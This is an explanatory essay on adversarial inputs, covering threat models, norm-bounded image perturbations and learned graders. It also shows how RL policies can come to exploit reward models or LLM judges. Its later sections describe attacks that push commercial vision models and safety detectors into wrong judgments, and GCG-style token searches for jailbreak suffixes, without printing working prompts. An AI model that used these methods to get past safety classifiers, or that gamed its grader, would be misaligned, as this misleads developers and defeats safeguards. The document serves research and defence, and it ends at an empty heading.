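# Which adversarial inputs are realistic: perturbation norms and the exploits a policy can reach

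## Adversarial inputs, threat models and learned graders

An adversarial input makes a learned system err in favour of whatever produced the input. A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Spammers word emails to get past filters, and malware authors rearrange code until a detector passes it as harmless. Researchers demonstrated such inputs against spam filters in 2004 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST). The field grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found a way to compute adversarial inputs for neural networks. Developers now train language models on scores from other models, and a text that earns a high score without deserving it is also an adversarial input, whether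 or not anyone meant to write it.

Most of the literature uses the term "adversarial example", which has a narrow and a broad sense. The narrow sense goes back to a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. They altered the pixels of correctly classified images so slightly that people saw no difference, yet the classifier's label changed. The standard illustration, which appears in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), is a photograph of a panda that the classifier labels a gibbon after an attacker adds faint, carefully calculated noise. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), gives the narrow definition as a condition. Given a natural input x, a distance measure D and a small number ε, an altered input x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′.

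In the broad sense, an adversarial example need not be close to any starting input. The OpenAI post defines adversarial examples only as inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term while helping to write Szegedy's paper, defends this reading. His *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) gives the example of a phone snapshot of an apple in a mesh bag, which a strong vision model tagged only as "material". Nobody had perturbed the picture, but Goodfellow had looked for an odd scene that the model would get wrong. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts the same definition, under which an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, even if nothing about the input itself is special. Usage still varies, and the glossary of Vassilev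 and colleagues keeps the narrow wording, "a modified testing sample".

The discussion below uses the broad sense, with two changes. For Goodfellow, an adversarial example must be intended to cause an error but need not succeed, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100 per cent by definition. Here the term requires success but not intention, so it covers inputs found by an optimisation process as well as those devised by a person. Optimisation is included because it finds errors that ordinary testing misses. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the failure. A search whose score rises as it nears the failure may find it quickly, even if nobody designed it to look for failures.

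### Threat models

Whether an adversarial input matters in practice depends on who could produce it. A threat model specifies what the adversary wants, what it knows and which inputs it can produce. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of any defence because, without a specified adversary, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Attack success rates also depend on the threat model, and *Physical AI*, a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing them across threat models (*Physical AI*, 2026).

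An adversary may want to cause any error or a specific one. Someone trying to get past face recognition into a secure building needs the system to misidentify them as a person with access. Malware authors care only about errors that classify a malicious program as benign.

Attackers' knowledge of the model ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute the gradient, which shows how to change the input to move the output in the desired direction. A black-box attacker can at most query the model and see its answers. Vassilev and colleagues call everything in between gray-box. Keeping the model secret protects it less than one might expect, because an attacker can train a substitute on the answers to well-chosen queries, compute adversarial inputs for the substitute, and find that many of them also work on the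 original. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except small, replaceable secrets such as a key.

The remaining element is the set of inputs the adversary can produce, which Goodfellow calls the attacker's action space. Everything below concerns this set. Under the narrow definition, the attacker receives a natural input and may move it a distance of at most ε. This fits many attackers poorly. A malware writer, for example, can change the code in any way that keeps it working, and has no reason to care how far the result is from some other program. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by the constraints on their inputs, from those who must make changes no human could detect to those who may submit anything.

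Limits on effort also restrict which inputs an adversary can reach. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists the required computation alongside knowledge and constraints. A model can misjudge an input that no adversary of interest could find in a reasonable time. A reachable input is therefore one that a particular adversary can produce with the samples, training or computation available to it.

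### Policies and the models that grade them

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens: words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and a few control symbols, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Drawing one, appending it and repeating the procedure produces a text. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

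π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

A model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The outputs may be code or actions as well as prose.

A learned grader is a trained model that scores or accepts such outputs. The classic kind is the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. It is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. Training adjusts the scores r so that σ(r(A) − r(B)) is close to the probability that a person prefers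 response A to response B, where σ is a function that maps any number to the range 0 to 1. The score is therefore an estimate of human preference based on a limited sample, and Lambert calls it a proxy at best.

A large language model (LLM) judge does the same work by reading instructions. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function that takes one or more samples and an evaluation context, such as a list of criteria, and returns a score, a ranking, a label or a written rationale. The later sections use the example of a judge that marks mathematics answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a set-up in which the judge receives a question, a reference answer and the policy's response. It outputs YES, for a reward of 1, if the response agrees with the reference, and NO, for a reward of 0, otherwise.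 If the question asks for the sum of the first twenty odd numbers and the reference is 400, the judge should output YES for a response that gives 400 and NO for one that gives 380.

Developers use judges of this sort because strict answer-matching rules handle free-form answers badly, and these judges are becoming more common. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a variant for open-ended tasks in which the judge marks each criterion on a list True or False, and each True adds that criterion's weight to the reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V4 replaces scalar reward models entirely with a generative judge that uses a rubric, with the policy itself acting as the judge.

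Safety classifiers are also graders. They label prompts, responses or images as permitted or forbidden, and the label may block an output, trigger an alarm or feed back into training.

Reinforcement learning (RL) turns grades into changes in the policy. In one common algorithm, GRPO, the policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, the grader gives each a reward Rᵢ, and the algorithm computes for each an advantage

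Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

The update then makes the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of responses with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose that the mathematics judge gives a YES to one response in a group of eight. That response has an advantage of about 2.6, and each of the other seven has about −0.4. The policy becomes more likely to produce whatever the successful response contained, whether that was a correct derivation or an exploit, meaning an output that the grader scores well although it fails the task. The calculation is the same in both cases.

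Developers often restrain this process with a penalty on the KL divergence, which is the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of the log of the ratio of each output's probability after training to its probability before. One purpose of the penalty, according to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), is to stop the policy from drifting into language that the reward model scores highly but that is poor or gibberish. Best-of-N is a simpler way to use a grader and needs no training. It draws N outputs from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, so the risk of exploits increases with N.

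### Three adversaries

An outsider who edits files or images can set every byte or pixel. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches and get past copyright detection by cropping the picture or re-filming a television screen. They also describe spammers who compose image attachments from scratch. The purpose of the file limits what these attackers can do, because viewers must still be able to follow the match and recipients must still be able to read the advertisement.

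Vassilev and colleagues use the term "direct prompting attack" for an attack that a system's primary user carries out through ordinary query access. In a chatbot, that access is a text box, which accepts nearly any string, including one that the user has computed on another model and pasted in. The user may have to get past input filters and limits on the number of attempts, but the string can be one they would be very unlikely to write unaided.

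By contrast, a policy whose outputs go to a grader can submit only what it generates. If the policy gives a response a probability of one in a trillion trillion, the response will in practice never appear, so the grader will never score it and RL can't reinforce it. There may also be no attacker in the usual sense. The developers want a better model, and the policy need not represent the grader or have any aim regarding it. The pressure towards exploits comes from an update rule that raises the probability of whatever scored well. Gilmer and colleagues treat adversarial examples as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Training a policy fits that description more closely than most of the attacks they discuss.

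A threat model still applies to this third case, even without a human attacker. The goal is a high score. Access is black-box, since the update needs only the scores, but the policy gets many queries. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used training batches of 64 prompts with eight responses each, or 512 scores per batch. If developers freeze the grader before training starts, the policy also has the advantage of adapting to a grader that does not adapt back. A person can also deliberately train a policy as an attack, as Zhang and colleagues did, and can then change the training set-up in ways that no ordinary developer would.

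Two very different responses could get an undeserved YES from the mathematics judge. One is the single word "Solution". The other is a few dozen tokens of gibberish, with scraps of several languages, stray brackets and bits of code. Real graders make both kinds of error. Zhao and colleagues found that many judges accept the bare word, and Zhang and colleagues found that a leading reward model scores some gibberish above good answers. Neither response is a small change to a correctly handled input, so the narrow definition hardly applies to either. An outsider or a user could submit either one with equal ease.

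A policy could plausibly learn to answer with only the word "Solution", since mathematics answers often begin that way and it would only have to stop there. It seems much less likely to write a particular senseless string of twenty tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of that length, and a policy that has learned from ordinary text will give most of the senseless ones a probability far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. It might still find a senseless string that works if many different ones would work, and its probabilities will change over thousands of training updates. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues doesn't settle the question. Their policy learned to produce gibberish through RL, but they had switched off the KL penalty and put a fixed scrambling of the vocabulary between the policy and the reward model, so ordinary sentences from the policy reached the reward model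 as nonsense from the first step.

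## Small pixel perturbations and the case against them

Under the narrow definition of an adversarial example, the attacker may submit only images close to a given starting image. Most research on defending neural networks in the years after 2013 assumed this rule, which gave the field an exact problem to work on. It is less clear that any real attacker faces this restriction, and by 2018 some prominent researchers, including Ian Goodfellow, were saying so in print.

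### The norm ball

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, scaled here so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Let x be an image with the correct label y, and let δ be a list of changes, one for each number in x. The loss L(x + δ, y) is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. An attacker under the standard rules looks for the δ that will

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

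The images x + δ that meet the condition make up the norm ball of radius ε around x. For d values, the size of the change is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the sum of all the changes, and with p = 2 it is straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest change dominates, so the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. Researchers also use ℓ0, which counts the changed values but is not strictly a norm.

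A typical budget is an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255, which lets an attacker change each value in an image by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image file. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in total, and the attacker could change every one by the full 8/255. By comparison, when a picture of vertical black and white stripes, each four pixels wide, moves sideways by one pixel, one column in every four flips from black to white or from white to black.

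| Measure | What it measures | Every value changed by 8/255 | Stripes moved by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.031 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance | 12.2 | 194 |
| ℓ1 | sum of all changes | 4,722 | 37,632 |
| ℓ0 | number of values changed | 150,528 | 37,632 |

People barely notice the shift, yet by the first three measures it is 8 to 32 times as large as the noise. The noise has the higher ℓ0 count only because it changes every value. The shift changes a quarter of the image, which still far exceeds an ℓ0 budget of a few pixels. Stripes make the arithmetic easy, but a single sharp vertical edge between black and white is enough to give a sideways shift an ℓ∞ norm of 1. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about most images.

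Changes as small as 8/255 can defeat a classifier because there are so many of them. Suppose a classifier's score were a plain weighted sum of the 150,528 values, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. Random noise of this size mostly cancels out and typically moves the score by about 0.12. An attacker who knows the weights can raise each value with a positive weight and lower each value with a negative one, so that all the changes push the score the same way and together move it by 47. Over short distances, a neural network behaves roughly like a weighted sum, with the gradient as its weights. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps along the gradient and pulls the image back into the ball whenever a step takes it outside.

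### A problem with exact rules

If changes smaller than ε never alter the right answer, every image in the ball of radius ε around an image x has the same label as x, so a program can count the errors without anyone looking at the altered images. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced the norm ball for this reason. They meant it as a toy problem and hoped that its solution would generalise to other problems.

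Counting the errors properly turned out to be hard. The standard score is the share of test images for which the attack finds a successful δ, but the attack only approximates the worst δ, because finding the exact one is NP-hard in general and no known method does it efficiently. A defence can therefore look strong because it confuses the search. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year and got round seven of them. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that this paper and two others showed to be weaker than originally reported. They also describe a warning sign they call hardness inversion, in which a defence scores better against an attacker with full access to the model than against one with less. The stronger attacker can always imitate the weaker, so this result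 means the evaluation is incomplete.

Later defences did little to solve the problem. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini described a defence from a top security conference whose accuracy rose under attack from 92 per cent to nearly 100. Carlini changed one character of the code to reverse the direction of the attack's search, and accuracy fell to 5 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the best defences' accuracy under attack rose steadily until 2020 and then levelled off over the next four years, although the field had by then produced about 9,000 papers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, still classed the norm-ball problem as largely unsolved.

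Part of this record supports using the norm ball, because critics could break the defences so decisively only when the claims were exact. Carlini estimates that he can check an image defence in two days, and doubts that anyone in the world knows how to do the same for a language model. Rando and colleagues recommend well-defined subproblems of this kind for work that aims at scientific understanding rather than the security of a real product. There is less support for the hope that a solution would generalise. The best defences of 2018 trained networks directly on attacks inside the ball, and the resulting robustness did not seem to extend to other threat models.

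### The 2018 critique

*Motivating the Rules of the Game* (Gilmer et al., 2018) is about the security claims in this literature. In more than fifty papers, the attacker receives a randomly drawn image and may change it only within the ball. Many of these papers presented the resulting defences as protection for real systems.

The argument starts from the premise that a defence improves security only if it stops something an actual attacker would do. Real attackers would keep their changes within a norm only if something forced them to. The papers' usual explanation was that a person might notice larger changes. That explanation works only if the norm tracks what people notice and some attacker needs to go unnoticed. Gilmer and colleagues dispute both conditions. They add that an attacker with the stated goal would usually have an easier way to reach it.

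On the first condition, the one-pixel shift shows that the ball leaves out changes people would hardly see. A larger ε includes these changes, but also images that look plainly different, because two images at the same ℓ2 distance from an original can look altered to very different degrees. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same uniform grey rectangle. A distance based on human perception would be better, but some of the best available ones are computed by neural networks, the kind of system under test.

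To examine the second condition, Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what limits their inputs, and looked for a real case of each kind.

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an input and may make only changes that no person could detect. They found no compelling case.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker receives an input and may change it in any way that keeps its content. The illegal boxing streams are of this kind, as are intimate pictures that someone posts to harass a victim, who only has to remain recognisable.
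- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that a person would take for a real input. An example is a television advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant, played while the owner is in the room. Researchers had already built sounds that such devices obey and people cannot understand.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that carries a certain payload, such as spam that still advertises the product or malware that still runs.
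- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything at all. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone by fooling its face recognition is in this position, and attackers had already fooled the iPhone X.

Many of these attackers would benefit from subtlety, since it can delay detection or make the attack easier to deny. But if an invisible change fails, any of them can make a more visible one or start with a different input, both of which the standard rules forbid.

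The easier alternatives are clearest in the example that defence papers cited most often, a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Researchers had made stickers that caused this error, but they were easy to notice. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can also put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle, in any light, whichever model the car uses. Wind also knocks signs over, some junctions lack signs they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. A car therefore has to be safe when its sign detector fails, whether or not anyone has tampered with a sign.

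Other popular examples fail for similar reasons. If a forged cheque fools only the machine, a bank teller who looks at the image will see that it doesn't match the transaction. When a machine can't read a number plate, a human reviews the photograph, so a driver does better with a spray that overexposes the plate and makes it unreadable to both.

The common reply is that a robust system should at least withstand small changes. Rando and colleagues call robustness inside the ball a necessary but not sufficient condition. This is plainly right for some attackers. An attacker who may change a picture in any way that preserves its content may also change every pixel value by up to 8/255, so a classifier that fails inside the ball also fails against that attacker.

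Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because a classifier that passes can still fail on other changes to the image. In 2018 the best defence for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had withstood every attempt to break it at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background around each digit, with no limit on the size of the change, and the defended classifier got every image wrong. They also drew a single line across each digit at a random angle. This attack used no knowledge of the model and took a median of six tries to cause a mistake. The test is also necessary only where the attacker can make small changes, as someone with an image editor can. A program that can submit only what it generates may be unable to produce most of the images within the radius, in which case the classifier's failures on them are little evidence of what that program can exploit.

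Another objection is that an attacker may not need to change the input at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the adversary submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed made some errors on ordinary inputs, and many defences increased the number of errors, which made this attack easier. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, fooled it in roughly this way with a granola bar and a traffic cone.

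Goodfellow, a co-author, dissents from this part of the paper. He argues that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against several models. He also thinks a designer should weigh accuracy on ordinary inputs against accuracy under attack according to how often attackers will be present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers using the assumed method supplied at least 7.1 per cent of the inputs. Goodfellow accepts the use of the norm ball in security work, but only after someone has estimated how often such attackers will appear.

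Carlini defends the research on different grounds. In the talk mentioned above, Carlini grants that nobody will alter a photograph of a cat to have it classified as guacamole, as one demonstration did, and that this is no real threat. Carlini considers the attack useful as an estimate of the worst case, because if a determined adversary can't make a system fail, chance won't either. Catherine Olsson's *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019) treats small perturbations as a proof of concept. They show that a safety case can't assume that a classifier never makes obvious mistakes.

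Olsson's conclusion is hard to dispute because it follows from a single example, but it applies only to systems that depend on a classifier having no such errors. Carlini's inference is that if no image in the ball causes an error, no accident that stays inside the ball will cause one. The reverse doesn't hold, because an image that causes an error may be one that chance or a weaker adversary would never find. In the weighted-sum example above, the attacker moved the score almost 400 times as far as random noise of the same size. A gradient-based search can therefore expose failures that no other process would encounter, and how much a failure matters depends on what else could produce it.

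Gilmer and colleagues do not object to small perturbations as a subject for basic research, which can explain a great deal about networks without identifying anyone who would attack one. Szegedy's 2013 paper was about a puzzle in how networks see and did not involve an attacker. The puzzle, which remains, is that a small perturbation changes the network's label while a person still sees the same cat. This difference between networks and people is real but incomplete, because later experiments fooled human viewers with similar images when they had only a moment to look.

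The critique changed how some researchers described their work but did not settle the matter. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) still called the norm ball the standard threat model and found it unclear how that model applied to real deployments. In a workshop talk, Carlini (2021) urged researchers to attack and defend real systems and remarked that norm-bounded changes don't matter for malware.

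### What real attackers do

Gilmer and colleagues had argued mostly from examples. Later studies collected evidence from companies that run machine learning systems. The best known is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), written by a team that included staff of Meta and Norton. It concluded that attackers mostly guess or follow rough rules of thumb, and succeed often enough that they don't need better methods.

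Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They also studied data from a security company's detector for phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most of the pages they examined were unlike anything in the training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades.

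They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were also the last to submit, so they used fewer queries but took more time, which researchers seldom count in their papers.

Two further observations help explain the pattern. Facebook's spam filter has several layers, some of which use no machine learning, and the first ones exist partly to block anyone who sends many probes. Spammers get delayed and ambiguous feedback, and may never learn which component stopped them. Apruzzese and colleagues also quote the head of AI at the security firm Sophos, who thinks the optimisation takes few resources compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable signature.

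This evidence could miss gradient-based attacks, because an input computed with gradients need not show any sign of it. Apruzzese and colleagues admit on their conference poster that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)". The phishing sample also consisted of pages the detector was unsure about, so a very successful adversarial page might have passed with high confidence and never entered the sample. The case studies show that simple methods work, but they can't rule out that attackers use gradients too.

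Surveys of practitioners support the same conclusion, with similar limits. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 people who work with machine learning whether anyone had circumvented their systems. Only five described an attack on the machine learning itself. Three of these attacks were evasion, where an input fools a trained model. In one, job seekers spammed a recruitment system. The other two were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents who reported them doubted that anybody had caused them on purpose.

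In a second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access. In 4.1 per cent of cases, outsiders could access both the model and its inputs, as a white-box evasion attack requires. The figure was 34.6 per cent for attacks that do not require seeing inside the model. Some 36.5 per cent of respondents allowed no queries, about 16 per cent allowed fewer than 100, and about the same share allowed an unlimited number. Only 4.8 per cent allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that most of the published black-box attacks in the comparison needed.

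*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection systems, reports that there is still no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade one. It bases this claim on earlier work by Apruzzese and co-authors and adds no new incidents. It describes blind changes as more practical because they require neither knowledge of the model nor queries to it.

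How attackers search for inputs is separate from which inputs they can submit. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker without gradients could reach similar inputs more slowly by trying random changes and keeping the best. Evidence that attackers don't compute gradients is therefore only indirect evidence against the norm ball. The direct evidence is that spammers and phishers make large changes whenever those work.

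### An attack that needs an ordinary-looking picture

In 2018 nobody could name an attacker who had to keep a picture looking unchanged, but there is now a candidate. People ask vision-language models about images and trust the answers. To exploit that trust, an attacker needs to alter an image so that the model gives a wrong answer but the user doesn't notice the change. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) built such attacks in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* and tested them on commercial models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2.

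The team used an old method. They could not see inside the commercial models, so they worked with several public versions of CLIP, which turns images and texts into comparable lists of numbers. They chose a target picture or phrase and used projected gradient descent to alter the source image so that its list came close to the target's. In most experiments, they changed no pixel value by more than 8/255. They then submitted the altered image to the commercial models, relying on it to mislead those models too.

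The team altered eight photographs of well-documented events, such as the Moon landing and the state funeral of Shinzo Abe, towards the phrase "fake news", and asked six models whether the events were real. Gemini called them fake every time, Grok 4.2 in 97.5 per cent of trials, GPT-5.4 in 67.5 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5 per cent. In another experiment, the team altered 90 portraits of celebrities. Four models failed to recognise the person in 84 to 96 per cent of cases, and named the celebrity the attacker had chosen in 22 to 54 per cent.

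The team also altered each of ten nude photographs towards ten pictures of dolls or teddy bears. Two commercial detectors classified all 100 results as neutral. Three image generators that had rejected the originals redrew between 70 and 100 per cent of the altered versions as cartoons, depending on the model and the kind of toy.

These results weaken two of the arguments against norm-bounded research. Attackers can get access to a public substitute more often than to the target's gradients, so the 4.1 per cent in the practitioner survey understates how many systems a gradient-based attacker could reach. There is also now a plausible setting where visible tampering would spoil the attack, because a user who notices something odd about a picture may distrust the answer.

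These attacks do less to justify the norm itself. Most users never see the original photograph, so the altered one only has to look like an ordinary picture of its subject, which is closer to the non-suspicious category than to the indistinguishable one. The attack with nude photographs is content-preserving, because the attacker wants people to recognise the forbidden content. The team treated the budget as adjustable. They raised it from 8/255 to 32/255 for pictures with prominent text, such as medicine boxes, because the models could otherwise read the text. They acknowledge that an attentive viewer can sometimes see the changes even at 8/255, but reply that a false story still succeeds if it fools only some of its audience. A small norm is a convenient way to keep a picture plausible in these attacks, but attackers would use a better method if they had one.

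The team chose the images by hand and ran all the attacks themselves, and they report none by real adversaries. But a real attacker could test many versions in private and publish only one that worked. In the experiments, a technique from 2016 still fooled leading commercial models ten years later, and Zhang and colleagues do not expect this to change soon. Most of the remedies they suggest leave the model unchanged, such as having models describe what they see so that users can spot a mismatch, and having cameras sign their pictures cryptographically.

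### Why the norm does not carry over to text

Limiting a perturbation to a small norm requires inputs that can change by small amounts. A pixel's brightness can rise by 8/255, but text consists of discrete tokens with no intermediate values between them. Token IDs don't provide a useful measure of distance, since tokens 4,000 and 4,001 need not be similar. A language model does convert each token into a list of continuous values, and a researcher with access to the model can perturb those. But the result usually won't correspond to any token, so neither a user at a keyboard nor a policy that writes text could submit it.

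Counting changed tokens, a relative of ℓ0, is the nearest substitute. It works badly because a small edit can reverse a text's meaning, while a complete paraphrase can preserve it. Changing one word in "This medicine is safe in pregnancy" can turn it into dangerous advice. Automatic scoring of image attacks depended on every input in the ball having the same correct label, and for text that assumption fails at a distance of one. If the reference answer is 400, the mathematics judge from the previous section should accept "The sum is 400" and reject "The sum is 380".

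Researchers who attack language models have mostly stopped requiring inputs to stay close to a starting text. According to Rando and colleagues, they nearly always allow any input, since any input might draw out a forbidden response. This makes results harder to compare. Discrete tokens also make gradients a weaker guide, and in early 2025 attacks devised by hand still outperformed automated ones.

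Text may nevertheless be easier to defend than images. In the same talk, Carlini points out that an image classifier can take in a million continuous values, whereas a prompt might be a thousand words drawn from perhaps 100,000 tokens. Carlini worries that someone might solve the problem without anyone being able to tell.

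## Searching for adversarial text one token at a time

An image changed by a small step along the gradient is still an image, but such a step rarely turns one token into another. The gradient applies to the token's embedding, which is a list of continuous values, and a slightly altered embedding usually doesn't match any token in the vocabulary.

One remedy is to let the numbers that represent the tokens vary freely, then convert the result back to tokens. For a long time this worked badly, because the nearest real token can have a very different effect from the point that the search found. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used two such methods to try to make a chatbot output 100 strings exactly, and neither method succeeded on any of them. Token search instead works with real tokens throughout and uses the gradient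 only to choose which substitutions to try.

### Estimate first, then check

Let L be the attacker's own loss, which is small when the attack succeeds. To get an undeserved YES from the mathematics judge, for example, the attacker would minimise L = −ln p(YES). If a token with embedding e gives way to one with embedding e′, the loss changes by approximately

ΔL ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the embedding of the current token, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. This is a first-order estimate: it assumes that the loss keeps the same slope all the way from e to e′.

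The estimate saves a great deal of computation. One backward pass, which computes the gradients, covers every position in the text, and simple arithmetic then gives an estimate for every possible substitution. Measuring the effects exactly would take a separate run of the model for each one. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) explains that most searches use the estimate to draw up a shortlist, then measure only the substitutions on it.

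In an invented example, the vocabulary has five words with two-number embeddings: apple (1, 0), brick (0, 1), cloud (2, 1), drum (−1, 2) and eel (3, −2). The attacker starts with the response "apple brick". The judge gives it YES with probability 0.10, so the loss is −ln 0.10 = 2.30. The gradient of the loss is (−0.5, 0.2) at the first position and (0.1, −0.3) at the second. Replacing "apple" with "cloud" changes the first embedding by (1, 1), so the estimated change in loss is 1 × (−0.5) + 1 × 0.2 = −0.3. The attacker calculates this estimate for all eight single-word substitutions, then runs the judge on the two with the lowest estimates at each position.

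| New response | Estimated change in loss | Exact new loss | Probability of YES |
|---|---|---|---|
| eel brick | −1.4 | 2.45 | 0.09 |
| cloud brick | −0.3 | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| brick brick | +0.7 | not measured | |
| drum brick | +1.4 | not measured | |
| apple drum | −0.4 | 1.61 | 0.20 |
| apple cloud | +0.2 | 2.50 | 0.08 |
| apple apple | +0.4 | not measured | |
| apple eel | +1.2 | not measured | |

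The attacker keeps "apple drum", computes new gradients and repeats the procedure. "Eel" had the best estimate but moved the loss in the wrong direction. Its embedding is twice as far from "apple" as the embedding of "cloud" is, and the slope at one point is a poor guide to the loss far away. *TAO-Attack* (2026) makes a related criticism of the estimate, that a token can rank high because it is distant rather than because it lies in the right direction.

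The estimate is also rough on real models. *Faster-GCG* (2024) compared the predicted and actual rankings of 640 substitutions and found an agreement of 0.044, where 1 is perfect. Adding a penalty on distance raised it to 0.285. The estimate did somewhat better in *ADAPT* (2026), which used it to find prompts that reveal what parts of a model respond to. The top-ranked substitutions included a disproportionate share of the real improvements, though many others were scattered through the middle of the ranking. These errors are tolerable because the search makes its final choice using exact losses. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) uses this tolerance to replace the true gradient with a prediction that takes less compute.

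### From HotFlip to GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) first used the estimate to attack text, by swapping single characters in news stories. Its search could change up to 10 per cent of the characters. It made a topic classifier choose a wrong label with at least 90 per cent confidence for more than 90 per cent of the stories, while readers' median accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. These attacks still resembled the small perturbations of image research. When each new word had to have a similar meaning and the same part of speech as the old one, swapping whole words fooled a sentiment classifier on only 2 per cent of the film reviews it had classified correctly.

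In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) dropped the requirement that the new words fit the text. They looked for a short sequence of tokens that would cause a chosen error when added to any input. Adding three unrelated words to the start of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent.

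In 2023 Zou and colleagues turned this kind of search on chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends a string of tokens s, the suffix, to a request x and minimises

L(s) = −log p(y* | x, s),

where y* is the opening of a reply that agrees to the request. They targeted only the opening because a request has many possible answers, and a model that has begun to comply usually continues.

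In the standard set-up, the suffix has 20 tokens. At each step, GCG shortlists the 256 most promising substitutions for every position, 5,120 in all. It picks 512 of these at random, computes the exact loss of each, and keeps the best. A run takes 500 steps.

An earlier method, AutoPrompt, was almost identical to GCG, but at each step it chose one position in advance and tested substitutions only there. With the same number of exact measurements, GCG made the open model Vicuna-7B output 88 per cent of the given strings exactly, compared with 25 per cent for AutoPrompt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG reached 57 per cent and AutoPrompt 3 per cent.

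### Why a tiny search succeeds

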